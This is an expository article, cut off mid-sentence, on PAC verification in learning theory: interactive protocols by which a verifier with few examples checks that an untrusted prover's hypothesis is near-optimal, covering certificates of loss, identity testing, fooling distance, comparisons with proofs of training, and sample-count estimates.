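# PAC Verification: Checking a Learned Hypothesis Compared with Learning One

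## The problem of checking a trained model against the best possible one

PAC verification is a problem in learning theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning from examples. One party has trained a model, or claims to have, using plenty of examples and computing power. A second party has little of either and does not trust the first, but wants to confirm that the model is close to the best available of its kind. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues posed the problem and gave the first protocols for it in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020).

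Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, motivates the problem with a sale. A seller offers a model for $1,000,000. The buyer tests it on a validation set, finds that it is 80% accurate, and must decide whether to accept the offer. That accuracy would be remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise tomorrow, but poor for telling photographs of cats from those of dogs. The price should therefore depend on how accurate a good model would be on the same task, which is harder to find out than the accuracy of the model for sale, which is easy to measure.

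### Loss, hypothesis classes and the cost of learning

A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts a label, 0 or 1, from an input x. Examples (x, y) come from a distribution D that neither party knows in full. One can think of patients arriving at a hospital, with y recording who turns out to be ill. The loss of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

L_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

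The seller's model has loss 0.20. To judge whether that is good, the buyer needs a benchmark. Learning theory takes the benchmark from a hypothesis class H, which is a fixed set of rules, such as all decision trees of a certain size or all the rules that one neural network can express as its weights vary. Opt is the lowest loss of any rule in H (strictly, the infimum, since there may be no rule that attains it). A hypothesis h is ε-good if L_D(h) ≤ Opt + ε. If the buyer chooses a class whose rules all predict poorly, an ε-good model may predict poorly too, because it only has to be nearly as good as the best of them.

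The realizable case assumes that some rule in H has zero loss, while the agnostic case makes no assumption about Opt. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) pictures the agnostic case as one where labels follow a rule in H, except that an adversary has corrupted them on an Opt fraction of the examples.

The amount of data needed for learning depends on how rich H is, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. H shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, some rule in H produces that labeling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. For example, threshold rules on a line output 1 for every x at or above some cutoff. They shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point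 0, so d = 1. Rules that split n-dimensional space with a flat boundary have d = n + 1.

Estimating the loss of one rule to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A learner has a harder job. It must compare all the rules in H on the same sample, and in a rich class some bad rule will fit a small sample by luck. The classical theorem puts the number of examples that agnostic learning needs at

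(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to a constant factor, where δ is the probability of failure that the learner tolerates. That many examples are enough, and in the worst case no learner can manage with fewer.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the cost moves between the realizable and agnostic extremes. From n examples, their learner achieves an excess loss over Opt of order

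√(Opt · (d + log(1/δ)) / n) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

which matches a known lower bound. Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives roughly Opt·d/ε² + d/ε. Take d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05. If Opt is 0, learning costs on the order of 200,000 examples. If Opt is 0.15 it costs 800,000, and the classical worst-case formula d/ε² gives 4 million. These figures leave out constant factors, and the constant in the new theorem is 7·10⁸, an artefact of the proof that nobody should read as a forecast. What one can rely on is the growth: every term is proportional to d.

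### The 2020 definition

PAC verification also builds on the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that depend on private coin tosses. Suppose someone claims to taste the difference between two brands of cola. A friend who can't taste any difference secretly tosses a coin to choose which brand to pour, then asks which it is. If they repeat this twenty times, someone who is only guessing has about a one in a million chance of getting every answer right. Twenty right answers therefore convince the friend of something they could not have established alone, without requiring them to trust anyone.

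PAC verification carries this over to claims about data. The verifier V and the prover P each have access to D. In the simplest version both draw random examples. They exchange messages, and at the end V outputs either a hypothesis h or the word "reject". Typically the prover opens by sending a hypothesis, and the rest of the conversation concerns whether V should believe in it. Goldwasser and colleagues call H PAC verifiable with respect to a family of distributions if there is a pair (V, P) that meets two conditions for every ε and δ above zero and every D in the family:

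- Completeness: when V interacts with the honest prover P, Pr[h ≠ reject and L_D(h) ≤ Opt + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.
- Soundness: when V interacts with any prover P′ at all, Pr[h ≠ reject and L_D(h) > Opt + ε] ≤ δ.

The soundness condition covers provers with unlimited computing power. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) restates the condition and lets the cheating strategy also depend on D, ε and δ, so soundness must hold even against a prover that knows the distribution perfectly. The verifier relies on its own coin tosses and any examples it keeps private, which the prover cannot see.

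Goldwasser and colleagues also require double efficiency, which means that the running time and number of examples used by both V and the honest P must be polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and parameters of the class such as d. Without this requirement, a protocol could count as a success even if the honest P took longer than a human lifetime to run.

Completeness rules out the verifier that rejects everybody. Nothing in the definition rules out a verifier that ignores the prover, collects 4 million examples and learns a good hypothesis unaided. Such a verifier satisfies both conditions, which is why the definition has interest only when V spends much less than a learner would, either in the number of examples or in their kind. (A verifier might get by with random examples where learning requires membership queries, that is, asking for the labels of inputs of one's own choosing.)

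The δ in the soundness condition bounds the probability that a given cheat succeeds. The probability that an accepted model is bad can be much higher. If 99 in 100 sellers cheat and each cheat has a 5% chance of being accepted, the buyer will accept about five bad models for every good one. Choosing a smaller δ remedies this, and the resources required usually grow only with log(1/δ).

A relaxed version replaces the target Opt + ε with α·Opt + ε, where α ≥ 1, and the original definition is the case α = 1. A larger α loosens the target, though only slightly when Opt is near zero. Suppose the buyer accepts a model with loss 0.20 under a protocol with ε = 0.05. With α = 1, soundness supports the conclusion that no rule in H has loss below 0.15. With α = 2, it supports only the conclusion that none has loss below 0.075, so a rule with 92% accuracy might still be in H. Once Opt reaches 0.225,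 the target for α = 2 is 0.5, which the better of the two constant answers, always 0 or always 1, achieves without any learning.

A protocol is proper if V only outputs members of H (or rejects), and improper otherwise. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) distinguishes three versions of verification by the distributions their promises cover. In distribution-free verification, completeness and soundness hold for every D. In distribution-specific verification, both assume that the inputs, ignoring their labels, follow one known distribution. The testable version keeps this assumption for completeness but drops it for soundness. If the assumption is wrong, the buyer may end up with a bad model under the distribution-specific definition, while the worst outcome under the testable one is that the verifier rejects an honest seller.

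### Why a known perfect rule makes checking easy

Suppose the buyer knows that some rule in H makes no mistakes. Then Opt = 0, and a hypothesis is ε-good if its loss is at most ε. After the seller has fixed the model, the buyer can draw fresh examples, count the mistakes, and decide whether to accept it. Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier accept if the hypothesis mislabels at most a 9ε/10 fraction of the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, O(1/ε²) examples are enough to accept models with loss at most 8ε/10 and reject those with loss above ε. The number of examples does not depend on the VC dimension, because the buyer is estimating the loss of only one fixed rule.

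With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this test must estimate the loss to within ε/10 = 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality then requires ln(2/δ)/(2 · 0.005²) ≈ 74,000 examples. Nearly all of them are needed only because the gap between 8ε/10 and ε is narrow. In the realizable case, an honest seller can collect more data and reduce the loss to 0.025, so the buyer only has to distinguish 2.5% from 5%. The buyer can do this with 2,000 examples by accepting the model if it makes at most 75 mistakes. On average, the honest model makes about 50 mistakes and a model with loss above 0.05 makes more than 100. A Chernoff bound, which is sharper than Hoeffding's for rare events, shows that the chance of a wrong verdict is under 5% in both directions.

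A learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, which is 200,000 for d = 10,000. If d were ten billion, the learner would need 200 billion examples, but the buyer would still need 2,000. So in the realizable case, the gap in examples between learning and checking grows without limit as d increases.

Checking can be easy even without a perfect rule. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that their test also works whenever Opt ≤ ε/2, since an honest prover can still get its error below 8ε/10 and the verifier still accepts nothing with error above ε. More generally, checking is easy when the buyer knows Opt, whatever its value. If a trusted authority told the buyer that Opt was 0.15, a few thousand held-out examples would again settle whether the seller's model was within 0.05 of it.

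### Why the agnostic case is hard

Usually no such authority exists. The buyer can still estimate L_D(h) to within 0.025 with 95% confidence from about 3,000 examples. But the condition L_D(h) ≤ Opt + ε also depends on Opt, the lowest loss achievable in H, which the buyer doesn't know. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis with a loss of 15%, which could be superb or very poor compared with the rest of H. The buyer can't tell which from the loss alone.

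A sample can completely fail to distinguish a rule that is the best possible from one that is not. Suppose D picks uniformly among 100 million inputs, H shatters all of them, and the seller offers the rule that always answers 0. In the first case, a fresh toss of a biased coin decides the label each time an input is drawn, and the label is 1 with probability 0.2. The seller's rule has loss 0.20, and no rule can do better. In the second case, a single toss of the same coin fixes each input's label permanently. The seller's rule still errs on about a fifth of the inputs, but because H shatters them, it contains a rule that matches every label and has loss 0.

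The buyer draws 3,000 examples. With probability about 96%, no input appears twice. In that case, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, with each label independently equal to 1 with probability 1/5, so the buyer cannot tell from the data whether the model on offer is optimal or 20 percentage points worse than another rule in the class.

A seller can prove that H contains a better rule by producing the rule and letting the buyer test it. But an honest seller needs to show that H contains no rule that is much better, and there is no obvious way to prove that. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore refer to the "CoNP-like flavor" of PAC verification. The prover must establish a lower bound on Opt that the verifier can check with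 few examples. For some classes, the verifier can do this with about √d examples instead of d.

Computation, as well as data, can limit even an honest prover. Double efficiency requires P to find a near-optimal hypothesis in polynomial time, but the 2025 survey lists only a few polynomial-time agnostic learners that work for every distribution, all for fairly simple classes. The survey also cites a discouraging result from 1994 that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions (rules such as "fever and cough and no rash") would yield an efficient PAC learner for all DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or".

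### Property testing and delegated computation

Two older lines of work come close to this problem. In the version of property testing that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron began studying in 1998, an algorithm draws examples from D and must decide whether Opt = 0 or Opt ≥ ε. In a more demanding version, it must estimate Opt to within a small error. Opt is the quantity a PAC verifier lacks, so if an algorithm could estimate it efficiently, the verifier would need a prover only to supply the hypothesis.

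The tester, however, has no prover to help it. A prover who claims that Opt is zero can give the verifier a perfect rule, which the verifier can check with only the 2,000 examples computed above. The tester has to determine whether H contains such a rule at all, a problem that many papers have studied. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the agnostic setting, there is a class for which verification with an untrusted prover needs roughly quadratically fewer examples than testing.

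Interactive proofs of proximity lie between the two. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes them as extending property testing by letting the tester delegate work to an untrusted prover. Chiesa and Gur applied this approach to properties of distributions in 2018, and Mutreja and Shafer regard PAC verification as a special case of that setting, in which the property of D is that a proposed hypothesis is nearly optimal for it. However, Chiesa and Gur allowed the honest prover to know the distribution completely, and their general bound for the verifier grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For inputs such as images, that number is enormous, while the VC dimension may be modest.

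Delegated computation is the neighbour that people most easily mistake for a solution. Cryptographers have protocols by which a server proves that it ran a given program correctly on a given input. Applied to machine learning, this becomes a proof of training. In the standard form, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe it, the seller proves that a committed model is the output of a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset. (To commit to something is to fix it cryptographically, so that one cannot alter it later.)

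Suppose the buyer of the 80% model receives a valid proof that the seller ran the training program as promised. The model may still be poor. The dataset may have been skewed, by accident or design. Or training may have got stuck, even on excellent data, in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although far better settings exist. Under PAC verification, the buyer must reject the poor model in either case. Delegated computation differs because it concerns a fixed input known to both parties, whereas the input that matters to the buyer is D, which the buyer can access only through examples.

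People who build proofs of training acknowledge this limit. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) assume an authenticated dataset, as earlier work on proofs of training does, and exclude a provider who forges the data from their threat model. The proofs are also slow to generate. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every step of 150 passes through the training data for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is small by present standards, would take 118,671 hours, or more than thirteen years. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per training step on the same network. They judge the approach impractical for large language models and instead prove the score that a committed model attains on data an auditor picks, which is useful to know but doesn't establish Opt.

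Delegated computation has some advantages over PAC verification. It applies to any program, and zero-knowledge techniques let the seller keep the data and weights secret. PAC verification works only for classes that already have a protocol, and the buyer learns nothing about how the seller trained the model.

### Buying models and replicating studies

The commercial case for PAC verification has grown since 2020. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, point out that the cost of training leaves most users dependent on pre-trained models from a handful of companies, with no guarantee that the companies trained them appropriately or that the data resembled the user's own setting. PAC verification addresses the second concern because D in the definition is the distribution from which the verifier draws examples. A hospital therefore verifies a diagnostic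 model against its own patients. Even if the seller trained in good faith on a different population, soundness guarantees that, except with probability δ, the hospital either rejects or gets a model that is nearly optimal for its patients.

Mutreja and Shafer sketch a business based on this idea, where a provider collects the data, trains the model and proves that it is good, while the client gathers only a small independent sample. They also extend the definition so that the benchmark can be a particular algorithm instead of a whole class.

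Interaction is an obstacle to such a business. Ngo and Kim note that both parties must be online at the same time, and that each new client may bring new challenges that could force the provider to rerun a large computation. A provider might refuse, or agree to do this only once, for a single auditor. Everyone else would then have to trust that auditor, whose data may differ from theirs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose using PAC verification in science, where many published findings fail to replicate. They acknowledge that researchers usually claim a specific accuracy for a specific hypothesis, which a replicator can check with O(1/ε²) fresh observations and no protocol. But they argue that many researchers also implicitly claim that no rival hypothesis in some class predicts better, which is harder to check. Their example is a study that finds a correlation between playing the accordion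 and a certain cancer. Accordion players and cancer patients both tend to be older, so careful researchers control for age. This amounts to claiming that no rule that puts more weight on age and less on the accordion predicts the disease better. Researchers make the same kind of claim when they present a regression formula as the best fit among, say, all low-degree polynomials.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give the example of negative results in genetics, such as a finding that no variant on a given chromosome is associated with a disease. Here H contains one rule per variant ("ill if the variant is present") and the two constant rules, and the study claims in effect that a constant rule is ε-good. This fits the formal definition exactly, but the gain looks small. A class with a million rules has VC dimension at most 19, so verification can't save much over learning. And if the disease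 affects 1% of people, the rule "nobody is ill" has loss 0.01 and is ε-good for ε = 0.05 regardless of any genetic effect, so a meaningful check needs a far smaller ε and many more examples. Confounding is a more promising case, because many interacting variables can make the class of rival explanations very large. They claim only that a protocol would be worth having if it made replication modestly cheaper for some kinds of study.

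## Saving examples by testing the prover's description of the data

To establish a lower bound on Opt, the prover can send a hypothesis together with what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss, a message that lets the verifier confirm that every rule in H has loss at least a stated number ℓ. The verifier estimates the hypothesis's loss on fresh examples, as in the realizable case, checks the certificate, and accepts if the loss is not far above ℓ. It is hard to find certificates that an honest prover can always produce and that take fewer examples to check than learning would.

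### A certificate for a single threshold

Take inputs between 0 and 1, and let H contain the increasing thresholds, each of which outputs 1 from its cutoff t onwards. A clinic might use such a rule to diagnose a disease from the level of a protein in the blood. Ill patients with low levels and healthy patients with high levels are both evidence against rules of this kind. The certificate is a pair of points a ≤ b that marks off one group of each:

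A = [0, a) × {1}, the examples to the left of a with label 1,

B = [b, 1] × {0}, the examples from b onwards with label 0.

Suppose each of these events has probability ℓ under D. Then every increasing threshold has loss at least ℓ, because it misclassifies all of A or all of B. If t < a, the rule answers 1 at all points from a onwards, so it gets B wrong. If t ≥ a, it answers 0 at all points to the left of a, so it gets A wrong.

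For example, suppose protein levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the disease affects 20% of patients below 0.5 and 80% of those above. The best threshold is 0.5, with loss 0.20. Setting a = b = 0.5 gives A and B probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 each, so the certificate proves that no threshold has loss below 0.1. This bound is only half of Opt because the proof shows that each threshold misclassifies at least one of A and B, but the best threshold misclassifies both. No other choice of a and b gives a better bound, because moving a to the right to enlarge A also moves b to the right, which shrinks B.

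An honest prover can always certify half of Opt. Let t be the best threshold. Its mistakes are the 1s to its left and the 0s to its right, and their probabilities add up to Opt. If the two kinds are equally common, a = b = t works. If the mistakes on the left are more common, the prover slides a leftwards from t until the 1s to the left of a have probability exactly Opt/2. The stretch between a and t must hold at least as many 0s as 1s, since otherwise moving the threshold to a would have reduced the loss. The prover can therefore slide b leftwards from t, picking up 0s, and bring B up to Opt/2 before b passes a. (This assumes that no single input has positive probability, so that both points can slide smoothly.)

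To check the certificate, the verifier counts how many of its examples fall in A and in B. It needs on the order of log(1/δ)/η² examples to estimate the two probabilities to within η. A single threshold has VC dimension 1, so a learner needs about the same number and the verifier saves nothing. The verifier does save examples when there are many thresholds.

### Many thresholds and one test

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a line divided into d stretches, each with its own threshold. The clinic, for example, might choose a separate cutoff for each of d groups of patients. This class has VC dimension d, because it can shatter a set with one point in each stretch. A certificate now consists of a pair (a_i, b_i) and a number ℓ_i for each stretch. The pair defines events A_i and B_i, and ℓ_i is the claimed probability of each event. The losses in the stretches add up, so if the claims are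 right, every rule in the class has loss at least ℓ, the sum of the ℓ_i. If the claims are off by η in total, the loss is still at least ℓ − η.

With d = 10,000, the certificate contains 20,000 claims, most of them about tiny probabilities. A verifier with 2,000 examples can't check them individually. If the groups are equally large, about four-fifths of the groups won't appear in its sample. But the verifier only has to determine whether the list as a whole is about right or substantially wrong.

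The verifier's task is identity testing, which means deciding from samples whether an unknown distribution equals a fully described one or is far from it. The 2d events, together with everything outside them, divide the examples into 2d + 1 cells. The certificate states a probability for each cell, so it fully describes a distribution over the cells, and each of the verifier's examples is a draw from the true distribution over them. Distance usually means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any event. For n cells, an identity tester needs on the order of √n/ε² samples to detect a distance of ε.

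A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a prover claims that 20,000 cells are equally likely. The verifier draws 2,000 examples, which leaves about 90% of the cells empty, and counts the pairs of examples that land in the same cell. If the claim is true, each of the roughly 2 million pairs coincides with probability 1/20,000, so the verifier should see about 100 coincidences. If half of the cells never occur and the other half are twice as likely as claimed, it should see about 200. These counts typically vary by only 10 or 15, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart without learning the probability of any one cell. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so with n cells, coincidences start to appear at around √n examples. When the claimed probabilities are unequal, a reduction due to Goldreich turns the problem into this one, roughly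 by splitting the likelier cells into smaller pieces.

An honest prover has only samples to work from, so its certificate will always be slightly wrong. The tester that Goldwasser and colleagues use is guaranteed to accept only if the total error is below a limit that shrinks like 1/(√d log d) as d grows. The honest prover therefore needs on the order of d³/ε⁴ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, far more than the d/ε² that learning takes. The verifier needs on the order of √d·log d/ε⁶ examples. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better tester would reduce the verifier's 1/ε⁶ factor to 1/ε².

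In the full protocol, the prover sends the hypothesis h, the certificate and ℓ in a single message. The verifier estimates L_D(h) to within ε/6 and rejects if the estimate is above 2ℓ + ε/3, so any h it accepts has loss at most 2ℓ + ε/2. A certificate that passes the identity test is off by at most ε/4 in total, so Opt is at least ℓ − ε/4. Together, these bounds give L_D(h) ≤ 2·Opt + ε, which is the relaxed target with α = 2. The factor of 2 arises because the certificates' lower bounds reach only half of Opt.

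The prover's message does not depend on the verifier, so a seller could publish it once. Every buyer whose data follow the same distribution could then test it on examples the seller has not seen.

### Is the prover really responsible for the saving?

For the class of d thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues show that two related tasks each take on the order of d/log d examples. One is learning to within 2·Opt + ε, when ε ≤ 1/32. The other is closeness testing, which here means deciding whether Opt is below α or above β for fixed α < β < 1/2. The saving therefore can't be explained by relaxing the target to 2·Opt + ε, or by the verifier estimating Opt from its own examples and needing the prover only to find the hypothesis.

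The proof starts from the problem of counting species. Suppose there are d possible species, and each one present makes up at least 1/d of the population. Valiant and Valiant proved in 2010 that an observer needs on the order of d/log d sightings to tell whether the number present is below one fixed fraction of d or above a larger one. Goldwasser and colleagues turn sightings into labeled examples. With probability 1/2, they take a sighting of some species i and place an example with label 1 a quarter of the way along stretch i. Otherwise, they pick a stretch at random and place an example with label 0 three-quarters of the way along it.

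If species i is absent, stretch i contains only 0s, and a threshold at its far right makes no mistakes. If species i is present, the stretch has 1s to the left of 0s, so any threshold mislabels either the 1s or the 0s. Mislabeling the 0s gives the smaller loss, adding 1/(2d). So Opt equals the number of species present divided by 2d, and anyone who can estimate Opt can count the species. A learner for the relaxed target would also be enough for this, because the loss of its output would show whether Opt was low or high.

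The same problem is easier with a prover, who can list the species and their frequencies. An identity test can then check the list with about √d sightings, many fewer than it takes to discover how many rare species there are.

### Earlier proofs about distributions

Protocols in which the prover describes a distribution and the verifier tests the description predate PAC verification. In one from *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018), the prover sends a list of the probabilities of all N possible outcomes. The verifier checks the list with about √N samples, then uses it to decide, without more data, whether the distribution has the property in question.

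Chiesa and Gur also found that a non-interactive proof, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it, reduces the number of samples at most quadratically. Interactive proofs can save exponentially more samples, but only if the verifier keeps its coin tosses private.

According to *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, Herman and Rothblum extended these results in 2022 by showing that about √N samples are enough for every label-invariant property, meaning one that doesn't depend on the names of the outcomes, such as entropy. Their proofs need only two messages. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) reports that, in some settings, the verifier can need only a constant number of samples when the prover has to show that a distribution is far from uniform rather than uniform.

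The cola test shows how such a large saving is possible. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose between D and the uniform distribution, draws an outcome from the chosen one, shows it to the prover, and asks which distribution it came from. If D is uniform, the prover can only guess, but if D is far from uniform, a prover who knows D will be right noticeably more than half the time, however large N is.

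Sellers in PAC verification can rarely make such an easy claim. They need to show that the data contain no pattern that a better rule in H could exploit, which is more like proving that a distribution is uniform. Distribution-free verification needs at least about √d examples for every class, whatever the protocol. PAC verification adds to the earlier work by letting H determine how detailed the description must be. For example, the clinic's certificate has 2d + 1 cells even if the protein level can take infinitely many values.

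### Unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer remove the factor of 2 and handle a more natural class, the unions of d intervals. Each rule in this class has d intervals within [0, 1], and it outputs 1 if x lies in any of them and 0 otherwise. With d = 2, for instance, a rule could flag patients whose protein level is too low or too high. The class has VC dimension 2d, so learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

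Their prover doesn't certify a bound on the loss. It sends a simplified picture of the whole distribution, and the verifier finds a good rule from the picture. The protocol has five steps:

1. The prover draws its examples and cuts the line into k = 12d/ε cells, each holding the same number of its examples.
2. For each cell, the prover computes the fraction of all its examples that lie there with label 0, and the fraction that lie there with label 1. It sends the boundaries of the cells and these 2k fractions to the verifier.
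3. The verifier checks that the two fractions for each cell add up to 1/k, and rejects if any pair does not.
4. The verifier draws its own examples, replaces each input by the cell that contains it, and runs an identity test on the 2k combinations of cell and label. It rejects if the test finds a total variation distance above ε/6.
5. If the test passes, the verifier computes the union of d intervals with the lowest loss on the prover's picture, and outputs it.

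The protocol is sound because a picture that passes the test gives nearly the right loss for every rule in the class. The first of two sources of error is that the picture records only which cell an input falls in. This matters only in cells where a rule's answer changes partway through, and such a cell must contain an endpoint of one of the rule's intervals. A rule has at most 2d endpoints, so there are at most 2d such cells, and their total claimed probability is at most 2d/k = ε/6. The picture may be wrong by up to ε/6, so their true probability is at most ε/3.

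The second source of error is that the fractions themselves may be wrong, which shifts the loss of any rule by at most another ε/6. Altogether, each rule's loss on the picture is within ε/2 of its true loss. The rule with the lowest loss on the picture therefore has true loss at most Opt + ε, because its loss on the picture is too low by at most ε/2, and the loss of the truly best rule is too high by at most ε/2.

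The number of cells determines how many examples the verifier needs. An identity test on 2k outcomes takes on the order of √k/ε² examples, and k is proportional to d/ε, so the verifier needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples.

The honest prover needs many examples because the test has limited tolerance. With 2k outcomes, the tester is sure to accept only if the fractions are within about ε/√k of the truth. Estimating a distribution over k outcomes to within γ takes on the order of k/γ² examples, and with γ = ε/√k this comes to k²/ε², or d²/ε⁴. Mutreja and Shafer point out that the limited tolerance increases only the number of examples the prover needs. If the tolerance were even tighter, the verifier would need no more examples.

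Both parties run in polynomial time. Mutreja and Shafer present the protocol for smooth input distributions, but they explain how to adapt it when some individual inputs have substantial probability. There can be only about d/ε such inputs, so the prover can list them separately.

The verifier in this protocol does the final optimization itself, using dynamic programming, so its saving is in data. It could also delegate most of the computation, because both parties know the input, the picture, which the verifier has already tested. However, the seller reveals more than in an ordinary sale. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the message has 1.2 million cells and 2.4 million label frequencies, from which the buyer could work out a near-optimal rule for any other class of at most 10,000 intervals. A seller who considers the data the valuable asset may not want to send that message.

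### Testing only the differences that matter

An identity test in total variation distance checks more than the verifier needs. For example, the uniform distribution on the line from 0 to 1 and the uniform distribution on a million evenly spaced points along it have total variation distance 1, the largest possible, because the event "x is one of the million points" has probability 0 under the first and 1 under the second. But the probability of any single interval differs by at most one in a million between the two. For a union of 10,000 intervals, the difference is at most 0.01, so the two distributions are almost the same for a verifier that checks only such unions.

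Bun and colleagues build this observation into the definition of distance. Given a class F of functions from inputs to {0, 1}, the fooling distance between distributions P and Q is

dist_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|,

where E_P[f] is the average of f under P. The name comes from the theory of pseudorandomness, in which a distribution "fools" a class of tests if no test in the class can tell it from the real thing. If F contains every function, fooling distance is the same as total variation distance. The smaller F is, the fewer differences count.

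Restricting F can make an impossible test possible. In total variation distance, testing whether a distribution over strings of n bits is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, and no finite number is enough for general distributions on a continuous line. In fooling distance, on the order of d/ε² samples always suffice if F has VC dimension d, because a sample of that size gives a good estimate of the average of every function in F at once. Learning also takes on the order of d/ε² samples, so PAC verification needs testers that use fewer.

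To apply fooling distance to loss, Bun and colleagues replace each rule f by the function that records its mistakes:

f̃(x, y) = 1 if f(x) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

They call the set of these functions the lifted class. The average of f̃ under D is exactly L_D(f). If two distributions are within ε/2 of each other in fooling distance for the lifted class, then each rule in H has losses under the two that differ by at most ε/2, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

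The prover sends a description D′ of the true distribution D, along with a hypothesis that is optimal for D′. The verifier confirms from the description alone that no hypothesis in H has lower loss under D′. It then uses its own examples to test whether D and D′ are close in fooling distance for the lifted class. If they are, the hypothesis's loss is at most ε/2 higher under D than under D′, and Opt differs by at most ε/2 between the two distributions, so the hypothesis is ε-good.

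Bun and colleagues show how to build a tester for the lifted class from any tester for F that works for every described distribution of inputs. The new tester first checks that the overall share of 1s among the labels matches the description. Next, it mixes real inputs labeled 1 with described inputs labeled 0, in the described proportions, and tests whether the mixture matches the described distribution of inputs. Finally, it repeats this second check with the labels swapped. If the description misstates the loss of some rule, at least one of the three checks will detect the error. The new tester uses about twice as many examples as the original, plus on the order of 1/ε² more.

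Such a tester has existed for unions of k intervals since 2015, when Diakonikolas, Kane and Nikishkin designed it for another purpose. It uses on the order of √k/ε² samples. A PAC verification protocol that uses this tester needs the same order of samples, which improves on Mutreja and Shafer by a factor of 1/√ε and matches the known lower bound in both k and ε. The improvement is possible because the protocol no longer has to test a grid of 12k/ε cells. The earlier test would also reject because of discrepancies scattered over far more cells than a union of k intervals could pick out.

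The same method works in higher dimensions, where rules can be unions of k disjoint boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Bun and colleagues use a 2024 tester by Diakonikolas, Kane and Liu to obtain the first protocol for this class. For a fixed number of dimensions n and a fixed ε, the number of examples the verifier needs grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k, while the number a learner needs grows at least in proportion to k. The exponent 6/7 may not be the best possible, because the tester solves the harder problem of comparing two unknown distributions, and the verifier already has a description of one of them.

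The saving for rectangles is far from practical. Even in the plane, where the logarithmic factor is (log k)², k^(6/7)·(log k)² doesn't fall below k until k reaches about 10²⁴. The number of examples also grows as a power of 1/ε, and the only available bound on the exponent is of order n²·2^(2^(n+1)), which for n = 2 is 1,024 times an unspecified constant. The result does show that a saving is possible for inputs that don't lie on a line.

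These protocols do not establish how much data or computation the honest prover needs. Bun and colleagues give the prover a complete description of D, place no limit on the length of its message, and let the verifier search every rule in H for the best one for D′. They suspect that efficient versions exist for the classes they treat. One obstacle is that their definition of a tester guarantees acceptance only if the description is exactly right, but a prover working from samples can only approximate D. The testers in the two earlier protocols allow for some error, so the honest provers in those protocols run in polynomial time on polynomially many examples.

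### Learning and verifying compared

The table gives the number of examples needed when d, the number of thresholds or intervals, is 10,000 and ε = 0.1. The figures leave out constant factors and the dependence on δ, and use natural logarithms.

| Task | Formula | Examples for the learner or verifier | Examples for the honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover | d/ε² | 1,000,000 | – |
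| Verifying d thresholds, α = 2 | √d·log d/ε⁶ | 920,000,000 | about 10¹⁹ |
| Verifying unions of d intervals, with cells | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 | 10¹² |
| Verifying unions of d intervals, with fooling distance | √d/ε² | 10,000 | not worked out |

The 2020 protocol for thresholds needs more examples than learning at this size. At ε = 0.1, it would save examples only if d exceeded about 60 billion. If its 1/ε⁶ factor became 1/ε², as Goldwasser and colleagues expect, the verifier would need about 92,000 examples. The two protocols for intervals reduce the million examples to 32,000 and 10,000.

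These figures understate how many examples verification needs, because they leave out some large constants. The protocol with cells uses 12d/ε cells and tests to within ε/6. Including just these two constants raises the verifier's requirement from 32,000 examples to about 5.6 million, which is more than the table gives for learning. With them included, verification at ε = 0.1 starts to need fewer examples than learning when d is around 300,000. This crossover point is only a rough guide, since including the learner's missing constant would move it again. But at any fixed ε, verification needs fewer examples once d is large enough, because √d grows much more slowly than d.

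The honest prover uses a trillion examples, a million times as many as a learner needs. The definition of double efficiency allows this, since d²/ε⁴ is a polynomial, but the protocol makes little sense for a single sale if examples cost the seller as much as the buyer. It reduces the total amount of data collected only if about a million buyers rely on the same message. It suits a seller who gets data almost for free, such as a company that records them in the course of its business, and buyers for whom each example is expensive.

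## Lower bounds on the examples a verifier needs

The interval protocols need about √d examples where learning needs d, and one might hope that a cleverer protocol, for some class, would need only log d. Mutreja and Shafer prove that none can. For every class of VC dimension d, the verifier in a distribution-free protocol with random examples needs at least

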